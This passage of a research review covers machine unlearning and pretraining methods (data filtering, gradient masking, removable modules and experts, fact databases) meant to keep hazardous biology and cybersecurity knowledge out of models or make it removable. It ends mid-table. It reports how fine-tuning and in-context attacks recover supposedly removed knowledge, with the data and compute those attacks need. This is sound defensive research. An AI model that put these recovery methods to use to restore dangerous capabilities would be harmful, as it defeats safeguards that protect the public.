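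If the model succeeded, it would be giving a kind of report it was taught to give in step 3. Starting with teaching is reasonable because a model can hold information without having a way to express it, as Jang and colleagues showed with invented capitals. If the model passed, researchers could repeat the test without the teaching and instead describe the stages to it in words.

It may be possible in principle for a model to recollect a training episode. Kuditipudi and colleagues trained small models on the same stories up to ten times, reshuffling the stories before each pass. The finished models' probabilities still correlated with the order of many of the earlier passes, so the weights had kept traces of more than one exposure. But detecting those traces took a statistical test over a large sample of stories, and to recollect an episode, a model would have to find such a trace for a single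 text.

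## Why suppressing training passages can leave hazardous knowledge in place

A model can retain a fact without being able to recite, recognize or name any text it learned the fact from. Removing the traces of particular texts may therefore eliminate little dangerous knowledge. For example, BalancedSubnet and the curvature edit stopped nearly all recitation of the test passages but left most factual recall in place.

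Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, argue that researchers have used "unlearning" for two different problems. Computer scientists coined the term in 2015 for systems that could forget particular data. Most early work responded to privacy rules such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which gives people a "right to be forgotten". Researchers later used the term for removing toxic language, artistic styles and knowledge that could help someone build a weapon.

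### Two targets for removal

In machine learning, training means reducing a model's error on a finite set of examples, while learning means reducing its error on the wider range of cases those examples come from. Triantafillou and colleagues define untraining as reversing training and unlearning as reversing learning. Both start from a "forget set" of examples. Untraining removes the influence of those particular examples, whereas unlearning treats them as a sample and removes the whole concept or behaviour they represent.

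Each definition compares the altered model with one retrained from scratch. Let $A(D)$ be the model that a training procedure $A$ produces from data $D$. Let $S$ be the forget set and $S^{\text{full}}$ the set of all examples of the concept in the training data. The two targets are

$$\text{untraining: } A(D \setminus S), \qquad \text{unlearning: } A(D \setminus S^{\text{full}}).$$

Retraining a large model is usually too expensive, so developers look for a procedure $U$ that turns the existing model into something close to the target. Chance affects training, for example through the starting weights, so the target is a range of possible models rather than a single one. $U$ succeeds at untraining if, for every set $R$ of possible models,

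$$\Pr[A(D \setminus S) \in R] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[U \in R] + \delta,$$

and the same holds with the two sides exchanged. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0$, no result could be more than about 10.5% likelier under one procedure than under the other, so the altered model would give almost no clue that the developer had ever trained on the forget set. Triantafillou and colleagues offer only a sketch of the matching condition for unlearning.

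What untraining does to a model depends on how much the examples influenced it. An example's self-influence is the same thing as its counterfactual memorization. Its cross-influence is the difference that training on it makes to the model's performance on another example:

$$\mathrm{xinf}(i, j) = \Pr_{f \sim A(D)}[f(x_j) = y_j] - \Pr_{f \sim A(D \setminus \{x_i\})}[f(x_j) = y_j].$$

Here $f(x_j) = y_j$ means that the model gives the right answer for example $j$. Untraining can then have three outcomes:

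- If the forget set has little influence of either kind, the model does not change.
- If it has high self-influence but low cross-influence, the model loses those examples and nothing else.
- If it has high influence of both kinds, the model loses those examples and also gets worse at others.

If a model would have learned a widely known fact even without the forget set, it is already a good approximation of a model trained without those examples. The correct way to untrain them is therefore to leave the model unchanged, whereas unlearning the fact itself would require a large change.

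### A date in forty documents

Suppose that 40 documents in a model's training data say that the bridge in the invented town of Tormouth opened in 1931. Other documents say that the bridge opened in the same year as the town library, and still others say that the library opened in 1931. Five of the 40 documents come from a local historian's website, and the historian asks the developer to remove them.

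Perfect untraining would produce the model the developer would have had with the other 35 documents, and that model could almost certainly still give the date. It might no longer reproduce an unusual sentence that appeared only on the website, and that may be all the historian wanted.

A developer who wants the model not to know the date has a harder task, because removing the influence of all 40 documents would still leave the two facts from which the date follows. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) reports this problem in practice. After unlearning, questions that required a model to combine several facts often recovered the supposedly removed knowledge better than direct questions did. To remove the date fully, the developer would also have to remove the library's date or the link between the two openings, although nobody objected to either.

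The example also shows that the definition of unlearning leaves it unclear whether documents about the library count as examples of the concept. If they do not, a model could satisfy the definition and still work out the date. If they do, unlearning one fact means removing harmless ones. The same problem arises with hazardous knowledge that follows from ordinary science. Triantafillou and colleagues acknowledge that developers often cannot list every example of a concept, and that a small forget set does not determine which concept it represents. They also exclude very general abilities, such as detecting edges in images, which cannot be traced to any identifiable part of the data.

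### Particular texts and dangerous answers

Privacy and copyright complaints often concern particular texts. Someone who asks a company to delete their records wants the model to be as if it had never been trained on them. A publisher that complains about a model reciting a novel is objecting to the copied wording. Triantafillou and colleagues classify both cases as untraining.

Some copyright and privacy complaints are requests for unlearning, not just for suppressing particular passages. An artist may object to imitations of a style, which is a concept spread over many works. A public figure may want details about family members removed from a model, however they are worded, but information about the figure's own career kept.

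Preventing misuse nearly always requires unlearning the hazardous knowledge. Someone seeking help with a weapon would do equally well with a paraphrase, a translation or an answer that the model had pieced together from several sources, so whether the model can recite a particular manual matters much less.

Methods that suppress specific training passages can fail to remove the hazardous knowledge in them. Triantafillou and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which algorithms removed corrupted training data when the developers had found all of it, but failed badly when they had found only some. They also cite work showing that gradient ascent can stop a model from producing the target sentence while moving the probability to paraphrases that contain the same information.

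Membership inference is a standard test of untraining. Triantafillou and colleagues argue that it is the wrong test for dangerous knowledge, since a model could show no sign of having trained on the forget set and still contain all the knowledge in it. Texts that appeared only once in training usually leave such faint traces that a model might pass the test before anyone had altered it.

### Stored facts that a model does not recall

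Models fail to recall many facts they have stored, even when nobody has tried to remove them. So although asking a model about the dangerous subject is a more natural test of unlearning, a failure to answer doesn't show that the knowledge is gone. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia to measure how often they fail to recall facts they have stored.

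To test whether a model had stored a fact, the researchers gave it the source text up to the point where the answer appeared, then asked it either to complete the statement or to answer a question about it. They counted the fact as stored if most of the model's gradable answers to either task were correct. They counted it as recalled only if the model passed four questions without the source text. Two asked for the answer in the same direction as the source, and two reversed it. For example, the reverse of "Where did the band Oasis play its first show?" is "Which band played its first show at the Boardwalk club?"

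Leading models of 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95–98% of the facts. They failed to recall 26–34% directly, and 11–12% even when they could reason at length before answering. The gap between storage and recall was widest for obscure subjects. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of facts from the most visited pages and directly recalled 84.6% of those it had stored. For the least visited pages, it had stored 94.5% of facts and directly recalled 63.3% of those it had stored.

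The definitions somewhat exaggerate the gap between storage and recall, because a fact counted as stored if the model passed either of two tasks, but as recalled only if it answered all four questions correctly. The definitions don't as easily explain why reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that these models had stored but not recalled directly, but a much smaller share of those they had not stored. Models also answered reversed questions at least as accurately as direct ones when they could choose from a list of answers, so they could recognize at least some of the facts they had failed to recall.

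Calderon and colleagues did not study unlearning, but their results undermine any claim that a model has lost a fact just because it no longer states it. An unlearning method could stop a model from stating a fact by making it slightly harder to recall, without erasing it. In *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, the method reduced the rate at which Qwen3.5-4B complied with hazardous requests by 91.4%, but the model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about hazardous cybersecurity knowledge fell only from 49.3% to 48.0%. The paper concludes that the method mainly steers the model towards refusing.

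*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) reports that training models to match the outputs of one without an unwanted ability did not fully remove the ability, which remained in a hidden form. A fresh model trained on the outputs of the unlearned model had much less of it.

### The relearning test

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, proposed a test that can expose hidden knowledge. They begin with a strict definition of removal. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If a developer has fully removed this date from a model, the weights should be no different, apart from chance, from what they would have been if the true date were 1949. In the language of information theory, the weights after unlearning, $U(\theta)$, and the answer, $Y$, share no information:

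$$I(U(\theta);\, Y) = 0.$$

Nobody can rerun history with a different date, so the test looks for the information indirectly:

1. Choose a set of facts that the model knows, and divide them at random into two groups.
2. Apply the unlearning method to both groups.
3. Retrain the model on the first group only.
4. Test it on the second group.

Retraining on the first group of facts can undo a general tendency to withhold them all. It cannot supply the answers in the second group if the facts are independent, meaning that nobody could work out one from the others. If the first group contained the library's date and the fact that the bridge opened in the same year, a model that had lost the bridge's date could relearn it from the retraining, and the test would wrongly indicate hidden knowledge.

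Deeb and Roger used four sets of multiple-choice questions: the years of major 20th-century events, general knowledge from the MMLU benchmark, hazardous knowledge from the WMDP benchmark, and the birth years of invented people. In each test, they retrained the model on 628 questions and tested it on 157 others. They removed overlapping questions from WMDP and split MMLU so that the retraining and test questions covered different subjects. To check that retraining did not teach the answers, they repeated the invented birth years test on a model that had never learned them. It scored at most 31.2%, while guessing would score 25%.

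They tested three unlearning methods, mainly on Llama 3 8B. One was gradient ascent on the unwanted facts combined with ordinary training on other text. Another trained the model on wrong answers. The third was RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), which disrupts the model's internal activations when it processes text on the unwanted subject and tries to preserve them elsewhere. The researchers measured success by

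$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy of the original model after the same retraining}}.$$

Every method had a recovery rate of at least 88% for facts the model learned in its original training, among versions that lost no more than 5% of their accuracy on other subjects. The methods had hidden most of the knowledge rather than removing it. Stronger unlearning did not solve the problem. On the set of historical dates, accuracy still recovered well after RMU was applied so strongly that the model's accuracy on the knowledge it was meant to keep fell to 25%.

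The 88% figure is not adjusted for guessing. If the original model scored 66% after retraining, a recovery rate of 88% would mean the unlearned model scored 58%. Random guessing would score 25%, which would count as a recovery rate of 38%. Counting only accuracy above chance, the unlearned model would have recovered about 81%, which doesn't change the conclusion.

For invented birth years, which the model had learned only in later fine-tuning, recovery was still high after RMU but below 35% after the other two methods. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes shallower changes, which are easier to reverse. In many unlearning studies, researchers fine-tune models on invented facts to have full control over the models' knowledge, so the results may overstate how well unlearning removes knowledge from the original training.

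Failing the test is more informative than passing it. If the facts are independent, a fact that retraining recovers must already have been in the weights, but a fact that does not come back may only be better hidden. Deeb and Roger note that retraining might not recover facts if a method hid each one in a separate part of the model. The test also does not suit skills such as programming, because practice on some tasks teaches a model to do others.

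### Methods that resist relearning

Later work found a similar weakness in other methods applied after training, including nine that *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared on hazardous biology questions.

The most resistant method so far comes from Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*. They recorded a model's activations on the unwanted text and found the directions in which these varied most. Ordinary unlearning mainly changed those dominant directions, which many texts share, and retraining on some facts reversed the change for the others. By their simplified theory, the share of the change that retraining reverses along direction $k$ is roughly

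$$1 - \exp(-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T),$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance of the activations in that direction, $T$ is the amount of retraining and $c$ is a constant. If $c\,\sigma_k^2\,T$ is 3 for a dominant direction, retraining reverses 95% of the change. In a direction with a hundredth of the variance, it reverses only 3%. Xiao and colleagues therefore strip out the dominant directions before computing the unlearning loss, so that training has to change the minor ones.

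They ran Deeb and Roger's test on Llama 3.1 8B. The table compares RMU with their best combination, which adds the new step to two earlier methods. One of those methods pushes the outputs of MLP layers away from their original values, and the other removes widely shared directions from each weight update.

| Facts | Original accuracy | RMU, after relearning | Best combination, before relearning | Best combination, after relearning |
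|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous cybersecurity | 57.6% | 54.6% | 25.9% | 31.6% |
| Hazardous biology | 64.0% | 49.8% | 22.8% | 26.4% |
| Historical dates | 68.4% | 64.3% | 25.9% | 30.9% |

After relearning, the best combination's accuracy was still close to the 25% expected from guessing. It also did little harm to general knowledge, with an MMLU score of 64–65% compared with 65.1% for the original model. The filter on weight updates contributed more to this result than the new step did. On the cybersecurity questions, accuracy after relearning was 55.8% with the first of the two earlier methods alone, 52.0% with only the new step added, 37.2% with only the filter added, and 31.6% with both.

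These are Xiao and colleagues' own tests. The formula describes changes that are slow to reverse, which does not mean the information is gone. They also argue that retraining could not reliably reconstruct the minor directions however long it continued, but this argument also relies on a simplified model of training.

Two papers from November 2026 suggest different conclusions. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) changes how each unlearning step updates the weight matrices. After a small amount of retraining, models unlearned this way reproduced less of the removed text than models unlearned with ordinary updates, under every unlearning objective tested. With one objective, the result stayed close to that of a model that had never trained on the text.

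Proud and Fram (2026), in *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, looked for a method that removed only the chosen knowledge or skill, withstood later retraining and left related skills intact. None of the methods they tested did all three. They used harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge, such as geography and programming in Perl, and models with up to 8 billion weights. They did not test Xiao and colleagues' combination, so the two results are compatible. On current evidence, some methods resist a standard relearning test much better than others, but developers can't yet rely on any of them alone to make a model with public weights safe.

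A low recovery rate can also be misleading. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports a relearning test on 11 altered versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Two versions of RMU regained 27 and 30 percentage points of accuracy on the removed subjects. Some versions regained little because the unlearning method had hardly changed them. A model can also seem resistant to relearning because its general abilities have broken down. A relearning result therefore means little without scores from before and after unlearning, and on unrelated tasks.

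### The wording of the data

How well unlearning works also depends on how the training text stated the facts. In *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) fine-tuned Llama and Gemma models on facts about invented people, training some copies on one description of each fact and others on several paraphrases. They then tried to remove some of the facts using two unlearning methods and three kinds of forget set.

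The score for each attempt measures how much of the other knowledge survived as the target facts disappeared. A score of 0.5 means both vanished at the same rate, and a higher score means the removal was more selective. In tests with new wordings, training on paraphrases gave equal or better results in 44 of 48 comparisons, though many of the gains were small. One of the larger gains, in Gemma 2 2B, was from 0.60 to 0.70. Half of the comparisons also used a second version of the score that does not adjust for how well a model knew the facts to begin with, which probably favoured the models trained on paraphrases.

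Varied texts may tie a fact to the person's name, as they seemed to do with the invented biographies. Unlearning that weakens this link would then affect every wording of the fact at once, which could explain why facts a model has learned better are easier to remove.

Facts that shared a passage with knowledge worth keeping were much harder to remove. When the researchers trained on paragraphs about individual people and tried to remove only some of the facts in them, scores ranged from 0.45 to 0.61. Removing everything about certain people worked better, as did training on paragraphs in which each fact had its own sentence. This is a problem for removing hazardous knowledge, which often appears in the same articles and textbooks as ordinary science. All these experiments used fine-tuned facts, and Deeb and Roger's results suggest that facts from original training would be even harder to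 remove.

The wording of the forget set matters too. In *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to remove knowledge of Harry Potter using either excerpts from the novels or a textbook about them written by GPT-4o-mini. To make the textbook varied, they had GPT-4o-mini divide the subject into 10 areas and list 20 points per area for each of four reading levels, from primary school to PhD. It then wrote five chapters on each of the 800 points, and the researchers kept the 20,000 longest sentences. They also tried a simpler textbook, written without the intermediate steps. The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B with RMU.

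| Forget set | Harry Potter quiz | Arithmetic word problems | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 75.6% | 75.3% | 63.8% |
| Excerpts from the novels | 36.8% | 20.6% | 50.0% |
| Varied textbook | 26.2% | 73.3% | 61.1% |
| Simpler textbook | 36.5% | 74.4% | 50.4% |

Using the varied textbook as the forget set reduced the quiz score almost to the 25% expected from guessing, with little other damage. Using excerpts from the novels removed less knowledge and did far more damage. An excerpt contains a lot of ordinary storytelling and may state few of the facts a quiz would cover, whereas a textbook states them directly and in many ways. In Triantafillou and colleagues' terms, the excerpts are the natural forget set for untraining the novels, but the textbook is a better sample of the knowledge to unlearn.

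Varied wording may also help removal last. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) describes research that attributes some relearning to similar sentence structure in the retraining text and the removed facts. The researchers paraphrase the forget set as a defence. The Harry Potter quiz cannot show whether the textbook made removal last longer, because it measures only what the model answers right after unlearning.

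### Matching the test to the goal

The right test depends on what the developer is trying to achieve.

| Goal | Most suitable test |
|---|---|
| Stop a model from reproducing a protected text | Extraction from many starting points, with repeated sampling |
| Remove the influence of particular records | Comparison with a model trained without them, including membership inference |
| Remove a private fact in every wording | New and indirect questions, followed by a relearning test |
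| Stop a hosted chatbot from giving dangerous help | Open-ended requests in many wordings |
| Publish weights that lack hazardous facts | A relearning test on independent facts, with checks on related and general abilities |

A company that runs a hosted chatbot controls the weights, so hiding hazardous knowledge may be enough if it is hidden well. Deeb and Roger accept that safety doesn't strictly require full removal, but they still recommend aiming for it because developers find it hard to judge whether knowledge is hidden well enough. Once a company publishes the weights, anyone can train the model further and could recover hidden knowledge, so an evaluation that only asks the model questions is inadequate.

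Dangerous skills have no equally good test, because a developer cannot divide a skill into parts that can't be inferred from one another, as they can with historical dates. If a model regains a skill after some practice, it may have kept the skill all along or learned it again. The most informative comparison would be with a similar model that had never acquired the skill and was given the same practice, but such a model exists only if someone has trained one on filtered data.

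## Training models so that hazardous knowledge is absent or removable

The surest way to keep hazardous knowledge out of a model's weights is never to train the model on texts that teach it. Developers can do this by filtering those texts out of the data for pretraining, the long first stage of training. Other methods train the model on the hazardous texts but collect most of what it learns from them in weights that developers can delete.

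Nearly all of these methods sort text by subject, so they do not separate memory of training episodes from general knowledge. If a model trains on a hundred articles about virology, these methods aim to remove everything it learned from them and keep everything it learned from articles on other subjects, including any exact wording it memorized. Memorization sinks come closer to isolating episodes because they assign neurons to individual texts, but every repetition of a text uses the same neurons.

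### Filtering the training data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove documents related to biological threats. A program first searches each document for terms from a blocklist, which Llama 3.3 70B compiled from 24,453 documents on sensitive biology. About 92% of documents contain too few of these terms to need further review and are kept. The rest go to a classifier, a small language model trained on about 198,000 labelled examples, which decides whether to discard them. The strictest version skips the classifier and discards every document that the blocklist flags, which removed 8.42% of the main pretraining data. The two-stage filter used less than 1% as much computation as training.

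A model can score 46% on the biology questions in the WMDP benchmark by always choosing the longest answer. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models scored no better than chance on that version. The researchers found no loss of ability on unrelated subjects.

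A filtered model can still learn the missing facts from new text. The relearning test measures whether hidden facts come back, but for filtered models it is more useful to measure how much text an attacker needs to teach the model those facts. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on 305 million tokens of the sensitive biology text, in about 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted throughout, whereas earlier safeguards added after training had typically failed within several hundred steps. One of these safeguards, circuit breaking, trains small adapters to scramble a model's activations on harmful text. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking, but did not improve the filtered models' knowledge of biological threats.

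The attack took only 17 hours on two processors, so computing power is not much of an obstacle. Getting good data may be a bigger obstacle, because the WMDP datasets and questions cost more than $200,000 to make.

Filtering doesn't stop a model from using hazardous information in its context window. When the prompt included the abstract of a relevant biology paper, the filtered models answered questions about it well. Circuit breaking blocked many of these answers, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract. This weakness matters less if the attacker could simply read the paper, and more if the model can combine many papers or explain them to someone who would not otherwise understand them. The test did not measure whether the models could do either.

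O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching the models false biology, using documents that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had rewritten to contain errors. This gave no clear benefit over filtering and often raised the filtered models' scores on the hazardous questions. The researchers suspect that the false documents still taught the models enough about biology to guess better.

### Controlling which weights a text can change

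A filter has to sort hundreds of millions of documents, and it does harm both when it misses hazardous ones and when it removes harmless ones. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that the classifier in *Deep Ignorance* can catch 98% of hazardous documents, but at that setting only 44% of the documents it flags are hazardous. The paper's own method, selective gradient masking, is a version of gradient routing, which uses the subject of a text to decide which weights the text can change.

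One method reserves a small part of each layer for the hazardous subject. In the smaller model trained this way, the reserved part was one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 MLP neurons. A classifier then divides the training text into three groups, and the training program treats each group differently.

| Text | Reserved weights during prediction | Weights that the text updates |
|---|---|---|
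| Labelled hazardous | On | Reserved weights only |
| Labelled harmless | Off | General weights only |
| Unlabelled | On | Both |

For text labelled hazardous, the program computes the gradient for the whole model as usual, then sets the part for the general weights to zero before making the update:

$$\nabla_\theta = \{\nabla_{\theta_{\text{reserved}}},\ 0\}.$$

After training, developers set all the reserved weights to zero. The general weights were trained to work without them, because the reserved weights were off whenever the model trained on text labelled harmless. The gradient masking that failed for repeated stories did not turn off the reserved weights during training.

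Under the scheme in the table, if the classifier confidently labels a harmless text as hazardous, only the reserved weights learn from it, and the model loses that learning when developers delete them. When a hazardous text is confidently labelled harmless, only the general weights learn from it, so the deletion doesn't remove what they learned. Shilov and colleagues recommend leaving uncertain cases unlabelled. An unlabelled hazardous text can change both sets of weights, but in practice it mostly changes the reserved ones, an effect researchers call absorption. This happens because once labelled examples have made the reserved weights good at the subject, similar texts produce stronger gradients there.

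In their first experiment, Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 64 million weights on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the subject to remove. They deliberately left some of the Spanish text unlabelled. When 20% of it, or 144 million tokens, was unlabelled, the finished model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on only 965,000 Spanish tokens. In effect, less than 1% of the unlabelled Spanish had leaked into the general weights. If a filter had missed the same text, the model would have learned from all of it.

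Models trained with this method lose some general ability. When 1% of the Spanish text had no label, the model's final English loss was about that of a filtered model 80% of the way through training. At the same English loss, though, the model was worse at Spanish than the filtered model, as intended.

In the second experiment, the researchers trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and tried to remove its knowledge of biology. They labeled the articles with Wikipedia's own topic classifier, so the labels contained realistic errors. They compared their method, selective gradient masking, with a weak filter, which removed only biology articles, and a strict one, which also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. At any given level of general ability, selective gradient masking left the model with less knowledge of biology than either filter did. It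 needed about 5–6% more compute than ordinary training to reach the same general ability.

The advantage over filtering was smaller when the researchers fine-tuned the models on biology. The table shows how many biology tokens each model needed to predict biology text as well as an unfiltered model.

| Method | Biology tokens needed |
|---|---|
| RMU, applied after training | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 85 million |
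| Strict filter | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 92 million |

Selective gradient masking therefore did no better than strict filtering on this test. But it preserved more knowledge of medicine, chemistry and the environment, so its main benefit is retaining useful knowledge that is closely related to the hazardous subject.

### A separate module for each subject

A hospital may need a model that knows virology, while a bank may need one that knows cybersecurity. Filtering would require a separate training run for each. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, instead add a small module for each sensitive subject to every MLP layer. The output of a layer is

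$$h_{\text{out}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i\,E_i(h_{\text{in}}),$$

where $E_1$ is the core module, which is always on, and each other $E_i$ belongs to one subject. The switch $m_i$ is 1 if module $i$ is on and 0 if it is off. With four subjects there are 16 ways to set the switches, so a single training run produces 16 versions of the model.

During training, a virology text switches on the core and the virology module. It always updates the module but updates the core only some of the time (half the time in the main experiment). A general text always updates the core and occasionally switches on a random module, so that the core learns to work with or without a module.

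Roland and colleagues trained a model with 800 million weights on general text and four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. With accurate labels, switching modules off worked about as well as training five separate models on filtered data and used a fifth of the computing. Training one model on filtered data and then adding a small adapter for each subject was simpler and also worked about as well, but unlike the modules, the adapters interfered with each other when several were on at once.

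The modules were most useful when labels were missing. The researchers measured how much of a removed subject remained by finding how far into training an ordinary model reached the same loss on that subject. With labels on only half of the data, filtering and adapters left the model as good at the removed subjects as an ordinary model 85% of the way through training. Modules reduced this to 60%. Much of what an ordinary model learns early about any subject is general language, so a model at the 60% point has not necessarily kept most of its specialist knowledge.

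To see whether the knowledge was easy to restore, the researchers fine-tuned each model on about half a million tokens from the removed subject. The modular models resisted this about as well as the filtered ones. This attack was much smaller than the one in *Deep Ignorance*, which used 305 million tokens. The researchers also did not test the effect of later training the models to follow instructions, which could weaken the separation.

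### Suppressing a subject during pretraining

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, asked whether training a model against a subject could make the subject harder to learn later than filtering alone does. They chose medicine as a harmless stand-in. First they removed the most medical 20% of a collection of educational web pages. Then, after every 50 ordinary training steps on the rest, they took one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed documents. In simplified form, the extra step is

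$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + c\,\eta\,\nabla_\theta L_{\text{med}}(\theta),$$

where $c$ sets its strength. This is gradient ascent, which often damages a model when developers apply it after training. Glarou and Jaggi think that it does less harm here because ordinary training continues to support everything else.

They then fine-tuned each model on medical papers from PubMed until it predicted them as well as a model trained on unfiltered data. The table gives results for models with about a billion weights. Its last two columns show how much worse each model was, before fine-tuning, than the unfiltered model at predicting the correct answers to questions.

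| Method | PubMed tokens needed | Compared with filtering | Added loss, medicine | Added loss, biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering whole documents | 0.10 million | 1× | 1.27 | 0.44 |
| Filtering, then RMU | 0.15 million | 1.5× | 4.69 | 1.13 |
| Filtering single tokens | 0.23 million | 2.2× | 3.04 | 1.01 |
| Filtering with suppression | 2.09 million | 20.4× | 4.09 | 0.59 |

Suppression made fine-tuning far slower and did less harm to biology performance than RMU or token filtering. Its gain over document filtering grew with model size, from about 3 times at 113 million weights to 13.5 times at 521 million. The largest model used a gentler setting, so its result is not exactly comparable with the others.

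However, 2.09 million tokens is only 0.01% of the text used in pretraining, and an attacker could easily collect that much. The figures also probably understate how much medical knowledge the attacked models still lacked. The unfiltered model had learned from web pages, so an attacked model fine-tuned on PubMed could match its loss partly by learning the style of medical papers. After a much longer attack, the suppressed model still did worse on medical questions than the filtered model, though by then it did no worse than the model trained with token filtering.

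Training programs keep running averages of recent gradients to guide each update, and the results depended heavily on whether ordinary training and suppression shared these averages. When they did, loss on biology abstracts rose by 25.6 in the smallest model, compared with 0.57 when each had its own. Sharing also made medicine look much more suppressed, but nearly all of the extra effect disappeared within a few steps of fine-tuning.

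### Adding removable experts to a finished model

All the methods so far require a new pretraining run. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, try to move hazardous knowledge within a model that already has it. Their method, REX, works on mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small MLPs, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. It has four steps:

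1. Find the eight experts in each layer that hazardous text uses most heavily compared with general text. Add copies of them to the model and weaken the originals.
2. Continue training. Hazardous text updates only the new experts and general text only the original ones, while extra terms in the loss teach the router to send hazardous text to the new experts.
3. Remove the new experts, then apply a light version of RMU to suppress the hazardous knowledge that remains.
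4. Put the new experts back for ordinary fine-tuning, and remove them again before releasing the model.

The table shows the accuracy of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, one of the three models tested, on hazardous biology and general knowledge. Guessing would score 25% on both.

| Version of the model | Hazardous biology | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2% | 82.4% |
| New experts removed | 62.9% | 78.6% |
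| New experts removed, then RMU | 32.4% | 77.2% |
| The same, fine-tuned with the new experts in place | 42.8% | 78.7% |
| The same, fine-tuned without them | 63.0% | 79.4% |
| RMU alone, then fine-tuned | 78.8% | 82.0% |

Jin and colleagues emphasize the 42.8% score, which is much lower than any usable competing method achieved after the same fine-tuning. But that result depends on having the new experts in place to absorb hazardous knowledge during fine-tuning, and people who download the public model won't have them. The closest test of what those people could do is the version fine-tuned without the experts, which returned to 63.0%, almost exactly its score before RMU. The same happened with a second model, Intern-S2, though the third, Gemma 4, recovered less. The fine-tuning data contained no life science, so it is very unlikely to have taught the models the answers, which must still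 have been in the weights.

Removing the experts thus seems to have had a lasting effect of about 20 percentage points, while much of the further drop from RMU was temporary. In Intern-S2, removing the new experts lowered the hazardous biology score from 79.4% to 64.3%, while removing the same number of randomly chosen original experts left it at about 79%, so the new experts do contain something specific to the subject. But once knowledge is spread through a model's weights, moving all of it into a few new parts is evidently much harder than keeping it separate from the start.

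### Keeping facts in a database

Some researchers keep facts out of the main weights for other reasons, such as making small models more accurate, but their designs could also make knowledge easier to remove. In *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2026) store facts in a database and train the model to look them up.

They first had a language model annotate about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia. Whenever the text states a simple fact, the annotation adds a lookup consisting of a subject, a relation and a value. In the sentence about the Tormouth ferry clock, the subject might be the clock, the relation its error, and the value "eleven minutes slow". The sentence then continues with the same words. During training, the loss leaves out the tokens of the value:

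$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t m_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}),$$

with $m_t = 0$ for those tokens and 1 for nearly all others. The model has to learn when to look something up and what to ask for, but gets no reward for predicting the value. When the words appear again in the sentence, it can copy them from the lookup. In use, it writes the lookup and a program fills in the value from a database of 54.6 million facts.

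The table compares models on three tests of factual accuracy: writing biographies (FactScore), completing statements (T-REx) and answering questions about obscure subjects (PopQA).

| Model | FactScore | T-REx | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model, 382 million weights | 14.0% | 52.0% | 22.7% |
| With lookups, same size | 31.9% | 58.1% | 50.8% |
| With lookups, database switched off | 12.8% | 38.5% | Not reported |
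| Llama 2 7B | 34.0% | 60.5% | 29.2% |

With lookups, a small model scored close to a model 18 times its size on two tests and well above it on the third. The lookups add tokens, so training and running the model take more compute, and annotating the text takes further work.

A developer removes a fact by deleting its entry from the database. On a benchmark of invented authors, this removed the chosen facts without harming the model's other abilities. But the model still scored 38.5% with the database off, so its weights help it complete many statements, either because it memorized some facts or because it can guess them. Anyone with the public weights could also restore a deleted fact by putting it back in the database, without any training. And the method covers only facts that can be written as a subject, a relation and a value. Instructions for a dangerous procedure, or the judgement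 to fix one that has gone wrong, would be much harder to store this way.

### Memory blocks for different topics

In *Pretraining with hierarchical memories*, Pouransari, Grangier and colleagues at Apple (2025) keep specialized knowledge in weights but load only the weights relevant to a given text. They sort 3.2 billion web documents into 16 broad topics, then divide each topic into 16 narrower ones, and so on for four levels. Each topic can have its own block of extra MLP neurons. For each question, a program finds the matching topic at each level and attaches those topics' blocks to a small "anchor" model, which is always in use.

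If a block at level $l$ has size $s_l$, the model loads $\sum_l s_l$ at a time from a bank of total size $\sum_l 16^l s_l$. The smallest model used blocks of 256, 64 and 16 neurons per layer at the first three levels and none at the fourth. It therefore loaded 336 neurons per layer from a bank of 86,016, or one in 256.

The researchers tested the models on questions that depend on specialized knowledge. For comparison, they gave each anchor a single extra block of the same size for every question.

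| Anchor | Loaded weights | Memory bank | Anchor alone | With the single block | With topic blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
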